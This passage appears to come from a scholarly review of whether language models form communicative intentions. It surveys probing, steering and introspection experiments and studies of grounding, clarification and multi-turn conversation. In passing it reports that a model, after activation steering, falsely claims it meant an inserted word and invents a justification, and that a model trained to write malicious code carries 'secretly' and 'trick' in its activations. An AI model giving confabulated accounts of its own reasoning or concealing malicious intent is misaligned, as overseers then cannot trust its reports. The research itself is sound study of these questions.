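More importantly, the first two versions do not require the listener to work out what the speaker believes. A listener who knows about the handle should mention it, and one who doesn't should try the window, whatever the speaker knows. A model that fails these versions has trouble keeping track of what its own character knows. This is a weakness, but it is little evidence of whether the model could act on somebody else's belief if it had followed the scene.

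Newer models are better at acting on what another player will think. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and 251 people play two games against computer opponents. In one, the player was an employee deciding whether to work or shirk, and the opponent was an employer deciding whether to inspect. The opponent adapted to the player, so a good player had to consider how her choices would change its predictions. GPT-5 earned about as much as people. In the other game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 outperformed people and adjusted to opponents that reasoned at three levels of depth.

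GPT-4.1 earned much less than people in the first game, but it caught up when the researchers had it predict the opponent's move before each choice. The prompt may have helped GPT-4.1 act on its beliefs about the opponent, but higher earnings do not always come from a better understanding of the opponent. The same prompt also greatly raised the earnings of a DeepSeek model whose predictions were no better than chance, and of Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose predictions were worse than chance.

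*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests the more difficult ability to plan actions that will lead somebody to hold a particular belief. On the false-belief tasks, GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points higher than people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 21 points lower. GPT-4o-mini's failures therefore don't show that language models in general cannot act on beliefs they attribute to others. However, none of these games requires the model to recognise what somebody is trying to tell it. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent benefits when the player can't predict its next move.

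### An intention that a model detects but does not act on

In the story tests, a model interprets what one character says to another. Kwon instead addresses the message to the model itself, and examines both its activations and its reply for the sender's intention.

Kwon wrote 120 messages in which a sender shares something she has made, with two messages for each of 60 objects. Both messages about an object end in exactly the same words. For a birdhouse, the shared ending presents it and mentions that it works now. In one message, the sender wants recognition and begins by saying that she rarely shows people what she makes but is proud of this. In the other, she wants an evaluation and asks the reader to be blunt about the birdhouse's flaws.

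Kwon recorded the model's activations just before it began its reply, and trained a probe to tell the two kinds of message apart. To guard against the probe merely matching certain words to labels, Kwon used eight wordings for each kind of opening and always tested the probe on wordings it had not been trained on. In Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, the probe was right 74 per cent of the time at the sixth of 36 layers and 100 per cent at the 24th. A classifier that used only word counts was right 48 per cent of the time, about chance. The increase from layer to layer suggests that the model works out the distinction as it processes the message.

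Two further versions test simpler explanations. The probe might have detected that one sender makes a request and the other does not, so in the first version Kwon had both ask for either celebration or criticism. The probe still scored between 90 and 100 per cent at its best layer in each of four models, compared with 69 per cent for word counts. In the second version, neither sender states what she wants. Each says instead that the object is a birthday present for her mother or that it is going in her portfolio. The probe scored between 87 and 95 per cent across six models, compared with 65 per cent for word counts.

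The probe also scored 99 per cent in both base models that Kwon tested, so preference training did not create the distinction. This fits Andreas's argument that predicting text can teach a model what writers want. But people usually answer a proud message with congratulations and a request for criticism with criticism, and a base model has to predict these replies. The probe may therefore be detecting which reply the model predicts rather than what it infers the sender wants.

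In Kwon's steering experiment, Qwen2.5-3B respected senders' wish for recognition in only 65 per cent of its replies and offered unrequested feedback in the rest. When Kwon added a direction based on the probe to the model's activations at layer 30, the figure rose to 98 per cent. Three people, including Kwon, judged a sample of the replies without knowing which came from the steered model. By their majority verdicts, the figure rose from 71 to 100 per cent.

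The probe correctly identified the sender's wish even in messages that the model answered inappropriately, which suggests that it was not just detecting the reply that the model was about to give. It might still have detected the reply that usually follows such a message, with the model's habit of offering help then overriding that reply.

Kwon argues that the steering acts on the sender's intention and does not merely suppress feedback. The direction was almost unrelated to the one that separated replies with feedback from replies without it, and none of 48 random directions had as strong an effect. But the steered model also withheld criticism from senders who had asked for it. In the two Qwen models tested for this, the share of these senders who received feedback fell from about 80 to about 10 per cent. Kwon interprets this as the added intention overriding the actual request, but the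 result would look the same if steering partly just stopped the model from giving feedback.

An explicit prompt about what the sender wanted raised the figure to 93 per cent, which is not reliably different from the 98 per cent reached with steering. A vague prompt to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45 per cent, apparently because it encouraged the model to help. So Qwen2.5-3B can respond appropriately to the sender's wish, but by default it often does not.

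Not every model showed the gap between detecting and responding. Three of the six respected the wish for recognition only 57 to 65 per cent of the time, and steering raised this to between 85 and 98 per cent. The other three did so 82 to 93 per cent of the time without steering. Kwon registered a test in advance that might have explained the difference, but the result was inconclusive.

All of this comes from one independent researcher's preprint. Kwon tested small, openly available models from an earlier generation, and outsiders cannot repeat the probing on the closed models that most people use. The evidence for steering also rests mainly on the contrast between recognition and evaluation. When Kwon instead compared senders who wanted a difficulty heard with those who wanted it solved, the probe scored 71 to 86 per cent, against 57 per cent for word counts, but steering worked no better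 than steering in random directions. The finding that models can detect what a sender wants therefore has broader support than the claim that Kwon has found the part of the model that makes it respond.

### From recognising intentions to having them

Kwon calls the sender's wish for recognition or criticism a communicative intent, but it is only a social intention. No result described so far shows that a model represents the sender's communicative intention, which is for both her and the reader to know what she wants. A test would need pairs of messages like the two guests with empty glasses, where both senders want the same thing but one hopes the reader won't notice. If a probe could distinguish those messages, the model would be representing more than the sender's goal.

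A model could pass this test without having communicative intentions of its own. Passing would remove one objection to treating models as speakers, since a system with no grasp of what it is to recognise an intention could hardly intend a listener to recognise its own. It would do little more, because recognising intentions also helps with tasks that do not require wanting to be understood, such as predicting what people will write next, as a base model does, or winning a game against an opponent.

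Acting on a speaker's intentions, rather than just recognising them, would be more relevant evidence that a model has communicative intentions of its own. But a model that congratulates the maker of the birdhouse and keeps its criticism to itself is doing what she wanted, as a cooperative listener would, whether or not it wants her to know anything. If she took the congratulations as sarcasm and wrote back, hurt, a model that had meant to congratulate her would have reason to explain what it meant. Kwon's experiment ends before she can reply, so it doesn't test whether models do this.

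## Whether models settle what to convey before they write it

Suppose again that the shopping assistant asks a customer who has seen a blue jacket and a green one, "Did you mean the blue one?" If the model has a communicative intention, some state inside it must play that role. Such a state would have to meet at least four conditions:

1. It precedes the words, so the model is already in this state before it writes "Did".
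2. It causes the words, so the model would write something else, perhaps a confirmation of the order, if researchers removed the state.
3. It survives a change of wording, so the same state could have led the model to write "Blue or green?" instead.
4. It depends on what the model takes the listener to know. A customer who had seen only the blue jacket would have to hear about the green one before the question made sense to her.

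The first condition applies to the message, not to every word of it, since people often start a sentence without knowing how it will end. Meeting all four conditions is not enough for a communicative intention. The guest who puts her empty glass where the host will see it has a plan that meets them all, since she could have tilted the glass instead, yet she is trying not to communicate. But it would be hard to say that a model meant anything by its question if it failed these conditions, and researchers can test for them by reading and changing the model's activations.

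### Planning a rhyme

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected it to write one plausible word after another and find a rhyme only when it reached the last one. To check, they built a more readable stand-in for the model, which breaks its activations down into features. Each feature is a pattern that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a word or a sound.

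At the line break before the second line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then contributed to the second line's last word and to the word "like", apparently because a comparison was a convenient way to end the line with "rabbit".

The researchers then changed the plan by suppressing the features for both words and adding a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. This changed the last word of the line only if they did it at the line break. When they added "green" or "rabbit" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the added word 70 per cent of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, Haiku originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a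 lone white rabbit". The model composed a new line to lead up to the added word, although neither word rhymes with "light".

In this model, a state at the line break precedes the words and helps to cause them. It is less clear how common this is. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model does not always plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui looked for the same thing in three families of openly available models. In all three, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, and did so better in larger models. But when they replaced these activations with activations from other text, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on them. A model can therefore carry information about what it will write without using that information to write it.

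Ordinary prose also takes a little planning. In a comment on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, one of the Anthropic researchers gives the example of asking Claude what to call someone who studies the stars. Claude must already have settled on "astronomer" to begin its answer with "An" rather than "A". But planning a noun one word ahead, or a rhyme at the end of a line, involves much less than settling on a message to convey.

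### Predicting an answer from the question

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked for information about whole answers. They studied four small chat models and the base models behind them. They recorded each model's activations at the end of the prompt and trained probes to predict six things about the answer:

- how long it would be
- how many steps a solution would take
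- which animal would appear in a story
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether a multiple-choice answer would be correct
- whether the model would judge a factual claim correctly

One story, for instance, began with a big car named Dependable, and the model had to add a sentence that introduced an animal. Before the model wrote anything, the probe had to predict which of four kinds of animal would appear. The model's sentence described the car cruising down the highway and only then mentioned a chatty parrot.

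The probes did better than random guessing on every task, and they still worked when Dong and colleagues trained them on one set of prompts and tested them on another. The probes predicted the length and the number of steps much better in chat models than in base models. They predicted the other features well in both.

However, a probe can predict an answer without finding a plan. Anyone who hears a student ask why the oceans matter to the global ecosystem can guess that the answer will be long, without knowing what the teacher intends to say. The researchers also had the models always write the most likely next token, so the prompt and the model together fixed the whole answer in advance. The probes show that the model had worked out some of the answer's properties early, in a form that a simple classifier can read. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown whether the internal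 states they probed influence what the model writes, so their results bear only on the first condition.

The probes were most accurate at the beginning and end of an answer and less accurate in the middle. Dong and colleagues suggest that models start with an outline, then concentrate on the next few words. But the outline may also persist in a form that these probes cannot detect. The models cannot report much of it. When the researchers asked them to estimate the length of their answers, chat models' estimates were far less accurate than the probes' predictions, and base models' estimates were almost unrelated to the actual length.

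### Settling on a topic

People asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting usually choose the food before they start to explain. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested whether Llama-3.1-70B does the same. They gave its chat and base versions eight open requests of this kind, and each version answered every request 50 times. The chat version's answers covered a narrower range of topics than the base version's on all eight. This does not show that the chat version chose in advance, because a model that often names the same food might still select it only when it reaches the point of naming one.

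The researchers therefore wrote the beginning of the answer themselves. "Haggis is" fits a request to describe haggis, but after an open request it probably conflicts with whatever food the model would have chosen. For every topic, the chat version was less certain how to continue after the open request than after the specific one. The base version was more certain after the open request, perhaps because the inserted words narrowed down a choice it had not yet made. So further training seems to make a model choose what to say earlier.

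In another experiment, G. and Lindsey asked the chat version to answer and then report whether somebody had inserted the start of its answer. A language model stores activations for the words it has read and uses them as it writes. The researchers left the answer unchanged but replaced the stored activations for the open request with those for the specific one. If the model had freely chosen a food other than the one in the specific request, it could now wrongly report that somebody had inserted the start of its answer. The researchers produced this error for all eight topics by trying different moments for the replacement, but for only five when they made it at the earliest moment.

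They also produced the opposite error. For five topics, the model had correctly detected an inserted opening, giving this verdict a probability of 56 to 99 per cent. After the replacement, the probability fell below 1 per cent for four topics and to 16 per cent for the fifth. The replacement worked even when the answer was already complete.

G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores its intended topic in its activations at the user's words and later compares this topic with what it wrote. But the replacement activations came from a request to describe haggis, so the model may have been comparing its answer with the user's request rather than with its own choice of topic. If the user seems to have asked about haggis, an answer about pizza looks out of place and one that begins "Haggis is" looks normal. A better test would use two open requests that don't name a food but lead the model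 to choose different foods. If swapping the activations between these requests had the same effect, the model would have to be comparing its answer with its own choice.

### Asking a model whether it meant a word

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tried to change what a model appeared to intend without changing the request. The user shows Claude a sentence, such as one about a crooked painting, and asks which word it brings to mind. Lindsey inserts an unrelated word, such as "bread", as Claude's answer. When the user asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?", Claude usually apologises and calls it an accident.

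Lindsey then repeated the conversation and added a pattern for "bread" to Claude's activations while it processed the sentence, before the inserted answer. Lindsey had found this pattern by recording the model's activations when a user asked it about bread and subtracting its average activations for other words. Claude Opus 4.1 now claimed that it had meant to say "bread". To explain why, it made up a short story in which "bread" came after the line about the painting, according to Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025).

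The full experiment used 50 random pairs of a sentence and an inserted word. Lindsey tested each pair with no added pattern, a pattern that matched the inserted word, and a pattern for some other word. The matching pattern made Opus 4.1 disown the word significantly less often if Lindsey added it slightly over halfway through the model's layers. Adding it after the inserted answer did not have this effect, so the model was not just more willing to accept any word that was active when it replied. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects, and many other Claude models showed smaller ones. A reply counted as accepting the word even if Claude then took this back, as in the "bread" example.

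The success rate of about 20 per cent that Lindsey reports for Opus 4.1 comes from a different task, in which the model had to detect a concept added to its activations and identify it before mentioning it. When no concept had been added, the commercial models made no false reports in 100 trials. Base models reported a concept no more often when one had been added than when none had. Models' answers may understate what they detect. In *Latent Introspection*, a model denied that anyone had added a concept although its activations showed clear signs of detecting one. Giving it accurate information about how models introspect raised its sensitivity from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent.

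Lindsey warns that introspection in these models is unreliable. The experiments use few prompts and a kind of interference that never occurs in training, and the added patterns may carry meanings other than the word they are meant to represent. Lindsey suspects that the model checks the inserted word against its earlier prediction of the next word. Lindsey calls that prediction an "intention" because the model normally writes what it predicts. If so, the model's answer shows only whether it expected the word, not whether it meant something by it. It is also hard to separate thinking of bread from intending to say "bread", because the user asked for whatever word came to mind.

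### The same message in different words

A passenger giving directions who says "left" when she means "right" will correct herself. She would not correct "the other way from last time" if that also meant right, even though she had not planned to use those words. Lindsey's experiment tests only whether Claude disowns a single unexpected word. To test the third condition, a researcher could insert either a paraphrase of the answer Claude was about to give or an equally surprising sentence with a different message. If Claude checks the inserted text against what it meant to convey, it should disown only the sentence with the different message.

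Some evidence suggests that models represent content separately from its wording. The Anthropic researchers who studied rhymes also had Claude 3.5 Haiku supply the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. It used many of the same features in all three languages, along with others that determined which language it answered in. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the question. In the rhyme experiment, after the researchers added a feature for "rabbit" during one poem, Haiku happened to end the line with "a timid hare", so the feature seems to have carried the idea of the animal as well as the word. But these are single words, and a model could plan a word's meaning without planning what to tell anyone.

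Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked more broadly at what a model is disposed to write. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which activation pattern makes the model more likely, on average across a thousand texts, to write that token now or later. They could then list the words the model was most disposed to write at any point. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer, so the activations behind them cannot be just predictions of the next word.

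After the model was trained for conversation, reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appeared in these lists while it was still processing the user's message. The base model lacked this assistant's point of view. When the researchers inserted an answer that went against the trained model's preferences, the word "BUT" appeared. So the model may settle on both a topic and an attitude to the request before it writes a reply.

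Gurnee and colleagues also found evidence that these states affect behaviour. They trained a model to state ethical principles if somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the corresponding states largely reversed the improvement. But their method is approximate and mainly finds concepts that a single token can express. A list containing "blue", "green" and "jacket" would not show whether the shopping assistant was about to ask the customer a question or describe the stock.

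### What the listener knows

The 12-month-olds who helped an adult search pointed more often at the object she had not seen fall. A model that met the fourth condition would likewise plan to mention what the user does not know and leave out what the user already knows.

Models represent the people they talk to. Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used probes to read a chatbot's internal estimates of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They displayed these estimates during the conversation and let users change them by steering the model. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the display helped participants expose biased behaviour, which suggests that the chatbot's answers depended partly on these estimates.

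A user's background can be a clue to what she knows. People assume that a chemist will understand a technical term, and a chatbot could use education in the same way. But it could also simplify its answers for anyone it took to be poorly educated, without considering whether she already knew the particular thing she was asking about. Knowing somebody's age or income would not have helped the infants work out which object she had missed.

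Other experiments also change what a model writes to a person without testing what the model assumes that person knows. Kwon's steering, for example, concerned what a sender wanted. Gurnee and colleagues found the words "secretly" and "trick" in the activations of a model trained to write malicious code. A programmer hiding something has to consider what others will notice, but a model could represent these words only because they describe the code. The fourth condition therefore has much less support than the first two.

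Researchers could test whether a model settles what to convey before writing it by letting somebody miss part of a conversation, as the adult in Tomasello and Haberl's experiment missed one of the toys. In a group chat, a landlady might tell the model in one message that the spare key is under a flowerpot and in another that the lock sticks. A guest who has seen only one of the messages then asks how to get in. If he missed the first, he mainly needs to hear about the flowerpot, and if he missed the second, about the lock. A probe could show whether the model's activations at the end of his question already differ according to which he needs to hear. Researchers could then look for the state that represents which message he has seen, change it without changing the text, and check whether the model tells him something different.

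## How models keep common ground and repair misunderstandings

Infants use the common ground they share with an adult to work out what she means. People in longer conversations also have to build common ground as they go. Suppose Rosa phones her brother Tom and asks him to bring the drill on Saturday. "The big one?" he asks. She says yes, and he replies, "OK. What's it for?" When she tells him she is putting up shelves, he offers to bring wood screws too. "No," she says, "the shelves are going on a brick wall."

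The psychologist Herbert Clark calls this work grounding. On his account, Rosa's request becomes part of their common ground only once she and Tom have good enough reason to believe that he has understood it. Tom asks for clarification with "The big one?" because he can't tell which drill she means, and he acknowledges her answer with "OK". His follow-up question, "What's it for?", seeks new information and implies that he has understood her so far. When he offers wood screws, he shows what he thinks she means, so Rosa notices a misunderstanding that another "OK" would have hidden. She then repairs it, as children do from 18 months when an adult misunderstands their requests.

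People usually give each other less evidence of understanding than this. If Tom had answered the request with "I'll be there at ten", Rosa would have assumed that he understood, because his reply is a sensible next step. Checking takes effort, so people do more of it when a misunderstanding is likely or would be serious. A good listener may therefore ask few questions, and we learn little from the number of questions a model asks unless we know how many it needed to ask.

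### How often models check

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compares GPT-3.5 with people at the same points in the same conversations. The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which one person was supporting, teaching or trying to persuade another. Each time this person was about to write, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message instead. GPT-4 then labelled the messages. The table gives the percentage of messages of each kind, first for people and then for GPT-3.5.

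| | Emotional support | Teaching | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 27.9 / 10.8 | 12.0 / 11.6 | 8.2 / 1.7 |
| Acknowledgements | 12.9 / 1.1 | 16.6 / 5.7 | 6.1 / 1.8 |
| Requests for clarification | 3.1 / 0 | 3.8 / 0.6 | 0.3 / 0 |

On average, GPT-3.5 produced these acts 77.5 per cent less often than people did. Part of the gap arises because the researchers counted a message as an acknowledgement only if it contained nothing else. People in a chat room often send "I see" on its own, whereas a chatbot usually adds something. The difference in requests for clarification is harder to attribute to the counting method.

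A model could ask as often as people do but at the wrong moments. Shaikh and colleagues therefore also measured agreement, on a scale where 0 means that the model and the person chose the same act no more often than chance, and 100 means that they always did. GPT-3.5 averaged about 11 for follow-up questions and for acknowledgements, and almost 0 for clarification. But there is often no single right moment to ask. Agreement between people averaged only about 37 on the emotional support conversations.

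In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people use chatbots for their own purposes. They had a language model label messages from ChatGPT and Bing Chat conversations, and from conversations in which a person played the assistant. They report that models were three times less likely than people to ask for clarification and sixteen times less likely to follow up.

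These figures compare chatbots with their users, not with people doing the chatbot's job. The chatbots asked for clarification in 2 per cent of their turns and their users in 6 per cent, but people who played the assistant also asked in only 2 per cent. Those people may have had less to clarify, since their tasks were more clearly defined. Still, the logs do not show that a chatbot asks for clarification less often than a person in its position would. There is stronger evidence that chatbots follow up less often than human assistants. Users followed up about 16 times as often as chatbots, but only 1.7 times as often as human assistants.

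Users also had to do more of the repair work with chatbots. Corrections and rewordings of earlier requests made up about 23 per cent of their turns, compared with 7 per cent when a person played the assistant. The chatbots gave users more than they had reasonably asked for in 45 per cent of their turns, compared with 5 per cent for the human assistants. A long answer that covers several interpretations can spare the user another question, but she then has to find the part she wanted.

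In these logs, chatbots acknowledged requests more often than people did, the reverse of the earlier result. This time a reply could count as an acknowledgement if it opened with something like "I can help you write a story" and then continued. Such an opening repeats the user's words without showing how the model interpreted them, whereas Tom's offer of wood screws revealed his mistake. We would expect both frequent acknowledgements and frequent corrections if the model had learned the wording of grounding better than its use.

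Shaikh and colleagues turned the logs into RIFTS, a test of 1,740 opening messages from ChatGPT users. They had trained a model to predict, from a message alone, whether the user would later need to correct the assistant, clear something up or follow up. The prediction determined whether the right response was to ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or do neither. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and five other models averaged 23 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected from choosing at random. They were right 96 per cent of the time when no question was needed and 2 per cent of the time otherwise, because they almost never asked one. However, the standard is strict, since it treats "What causes tailbone pain?" as a message that calls for clarification, and many people would simply answer it.

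### Why they ask so little

A model may rarely ask questions because it can't tell when to, because training has discouraged it or because nobody has told it to. In the 2023 study, Shaikh and colleagues tested the effect of training on Mistral 7B, a small open model. They finetuned it on example dialogues and then gave it preference training, saving ten versions during each stage. Finetuning had no detectable effect on how well the model's grounding acts matched people's, but the match got worse for all three kinds of act during preference training.

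The preference data may explain this. Of the answers marked as better, 13.8 per cent contained a question, compared with 18.4 per cent of those marked as worse. These judgements were synthetic, but models trained on human preferences changed in a similar way. Their agreement with people fell by about 40 per cent, and they produced grounding acts 7 to 12 per cent less often. Raters who see only one reply may undervalue questions, the problem CollabLLM tries to solve.

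Preference training can't be the whole explanation. After finetuning alone, Mistral asked for clarification in only 0.5 per cent of its messages, compared with 3.1 per cent for people. Preference training then reduced its follow-up questions from 20 to 16 per cent of messages but increased its acknowledgements from 12 to 19 per cent. The experiment is therefore better evidence that preference training harms a model's timing than that it stops the model from asking.

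When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to clarify where necessary, follow up and show that it had understood, follow-up questions rose from 11 to 42 per cent of its emotional support messages, compared with 28 per cent for people. They conclude that prompting makes models overeager without much improving their timing. This is fair for clarification, where the model's agreement with people about when to ask fell slightly below chance. For follow-up questions, however, agreement rose from 12 to 26, compared with 36 between people, so the instruction also improved the model's timing.

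The 2025 team told a model to ask a question only when their predictor indicated likely trouble. This raised the score of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on RIFTS to 54 per cent, more than twice that of any model without this help. But the researchers had used similar predictors to choose the test messages and decide which responses were right. The result shows that even a small model can ask when told to, but not whether it could identify when a question is needed without the predictor.

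### Details that arrive one at a time

Besides asking for clarification, a listener can avoid a misunderstanding by waiting, or by giving a provisional answer and changing it later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do this by splitting up tasks they can usually solve. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for his snowball fight, then adds one fact per message. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will get three hours.

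The researchers split 600 instructions into separate details, for tasks such as writing programs, querying databases, solving maths problems and summarising documents. A language model played the user and decided which detail to reveal next. The researchers tested 15 models ten times on each instruction, without telling them that details were missing. A conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had no more details to add, so a model could guess wrongly early on and still succeed.

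When an instruction was split across several messages, models scored 39 per cent lower on average than when they received it all at once. They achieved 95 per cent of their original scores when they received the same pieces as a list in one message, so the researchers' rewording of the tasks does not explain the drop. Scores fell even when a task was split into only two messages. Two models that reason before answering, o3 and DeepSeek R1, did no better. Their replies were a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

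Laban and colleagues also compared each model's best and worst runs on the same task. When the details arrived separately, scores at the 90th percentile fell by only 16 per cent, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. So the models usually had the ability to do the task but did not do it reliably.

Laban and colleagues found that models proposed complete answers too early and then relied on them too heavily. In Clark's terms, a model's guess about a missing detail becomes common ground only when the user accepts it. If Tom had silently assumed that Rosa's wall was wooden, he should not have treated this as something they both knew. The researchers suggest that long replies lead to this sort of mistake because models fail to distinguish the user's requirements from their own earlier text.

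Reminding the model of the details helps only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 per cent when it received the full instructions at once and 59 per cent when they were split across messages. When the user restated everything in a final message, it scored 77 per cent. That message contained all the information, so the remaining loss must have come from the earlier conversation, which included the model's own mistaken answers.

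Newer models have improved a little. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban and his team repeated the test in early 2026 on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average loss fell from 39 to 33 per cent. On Python programming tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 of the same tasks for eight models, some released in 2026. Average accuracy fell from 92 per cent with one message to 55 per cent with several. Their per-task results work out to a drop from 93 to 63 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 95 to 61 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. These figures aren't directly comparable with Laban's, because Chen and colleagues scored only the last answer, so a model got no credit for an earlier correct one.

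The losses also varied greatly between tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell only from 96 to 93 per cent on programming, but from 94 to 43 per cent on database queries. Five of the eight models scored 42 or 43 per cent on the split database tasks, although they differ widely in size. They probably failed for a shared reason, perhaps the design of the test, such as how the last message prompts a reply.

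Chen and colleagues also tested whether models can distinguish what someone has mentioned from what both parties have agreed. In one problem, the user needs a price for four bags, suggests two instead, and then either accepts or rejects the change. A rejected suggestion should leave the answer the same, but it lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points on average, compared with 6 points for an accepted one. The rejected detail appeared in 60 per cent of the new errors. Accuracy fell by about 4 points even when the user asked about a detail without proposing to change it.

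People also get confused when somebody keeps changing her mind, and Chen and colleagues did not test human participants. But the models' accuracy fell by 7.5 points even when the suggestion and its rejection came in the same message as the task. Maintaining common ground requires keeping the rejected suggestion apart from what the user still wants, and the models often failed to do this even though she had explicitly rejected the change.

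### Models that learn to wait

If models lacked the ability to combine details from several messages, a little training should not be enough to fix the problem. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to delay answering until they had the information they needed. The training began with example conversations in which the assistant did this. Early in a conversation, when it could hardly guess what was missing, the assistant invited more detail. Later it asked for a specific fact, but only if another model confirmed that the fact was missing and necessary.

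After this stage the models put off answering too often, much as GPT-3.5 asked too many questions when told to ask. The researchers therefore trained each model further to match the answers it gave when it received the whole task at once. The model had the same information by the end either way, so the training added no outside knowledge of how to solve the problem.

On split maths problems, the trained models reached 92 to 100 per cent of their original single-message performance. They used up to a third fewer tokens, and with a little more training they regained most of their losses on database queries and on choosing commands for software tools. This is the best evidence that the problem is habit, at least for these fairly simple tasks. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by adding a separate mediator that turns the user's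 messages into explicit instructions, which considerably reduced the losses without retraining the assistant.

Neither study shows which stage of ordinary training creates the habit. Training on single replies is a plausible cause, but the models may also have learned it from ordinary text, where a question usually comes with enough detail to answer it.

A model that only seeks results or imitates dialogue could also learn when to ask and when to answer, so this improvement, like CollabLLM's, does not show that the models care about understanding the user.

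### Choosing words for a listener

Asking for clarification helps a model understand the user, but to have a communicative intention, the model must intend to be understood. Reference games come closer to testing for this intention. Two partners have the same set of pictures, and one describes a picture so that the other can pick it out. In Clark's well-known versions, the pictures were tangrams, abstract figures built from simple shapes, which have no ordinary names. People's descriptions grow shorter over several rounds with the same pictures. A speaker might begin with "the one that looks like somebody kneeling and holding out a tray" and end with "the waiter", which an outsider who heard only the last round would not understand.

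In 2012, the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman proposed a formula for how a speaker chooses her words in such games, as part of what researchers now call the rational speech act model. Let L(o | w) be the probability that a listener who takes words literally picks object o when he hears w. A speaker who wants him to pick o chooses w with this probability:

S(w | o) ∝ exp(α × [ln L(o | w) − cost(w)])

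The sign ∝ means we calculate the right-hand side for every expression she could use, then divide each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The cost is the effort of saying w, and α is how strongly she prefers the best choice.

Suppose a blue jacket, a green jacket and a blue scarf are lying on a counter. The speaker may say only "blue", "green", "jacket" or "scarf". To keep things simple, let α be 1 and make every word free. If she wants the green jacket, "green" leads the listener to it for certain, while "jacket" gives him a one in two chance. She therefore says "green" with this probability:

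1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3

She says "jacket" with probability 1/3. If she wants the blue jacket, no word singles it out, so she says "blue" or "jacket" with probability 1/2 each.

A listener who knows how she chooses can do better than one who takes her literally. When he hears "jacket", he can reason that she would probably have said "green" if she had wanted the green one. If she was equally likely to want any of the three things, the probability that she wants the blue jacket is:

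(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 3/5

The formula also explains why descriptions get shorter. Suppose the long description of the kneeling figure works 90 per cent of the time and takes 1 unit of effort, while "the waiter" works 30 per cent of the time and takes 0.2 units. The speaker chooses the short description with a probability of 0.43. This rises to 0.69 once the partners have used it successfully and the speaker can expect the listener to understand it 90 per cent of the time.

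This speaker chooses words by their effect on a listener, which models do not do according to the imitation account. But the speaker may care only that the listener picks the right object. The formula does not require her to want the listener to recognise her intention, so a model that fitted the formula perfectly could still be a result-seeker.

Hua and Artzi's *Talk Less, Interact Better* (2024) tested whether models that process images shorten their descriptions. In one version, the model had to describe one of four similar pictures, for example of bananas and apples on different cloths, in fewer than 20 words and without using the picture's label. It then received the listener's choice and could adjust its next message. The same pictures came back over many rounds, so a short name would have saved effort.

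Some models could follow a partner whose descriptions grew shorter. But when speaking, they did not shorten their own descriptions unless the researchers gave them detailed instructions to, and even then only some did. The difference matters for the imitation account because a model that can follow a partner's short names has the knowledge it needs to use them. It may have no incentive to, since writing another ten words takes a model no obvious effort and raters often like thorough answers, whereas people save their own effort as well as their partner's by being brief. The 20-word limit also left the models less room to shorten their descriptions than people have in an open conversation.

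These models date from 2024. Hua, Artzi and a colleague later finetuned language models on examples of people settling on shorter expressions during a conversation, and the models became better at forming such conventions themselves, so failure to shorten is weak evidence of a permanent inability. But because the researchers showed the models the pattern they were looking for, success after this training is also weak evidence of a communicative intention. A model that had learned only to shorten repeated descriptions would do so even with a new partner, who could not know what "the waiter" meant.

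### Partners who know different things

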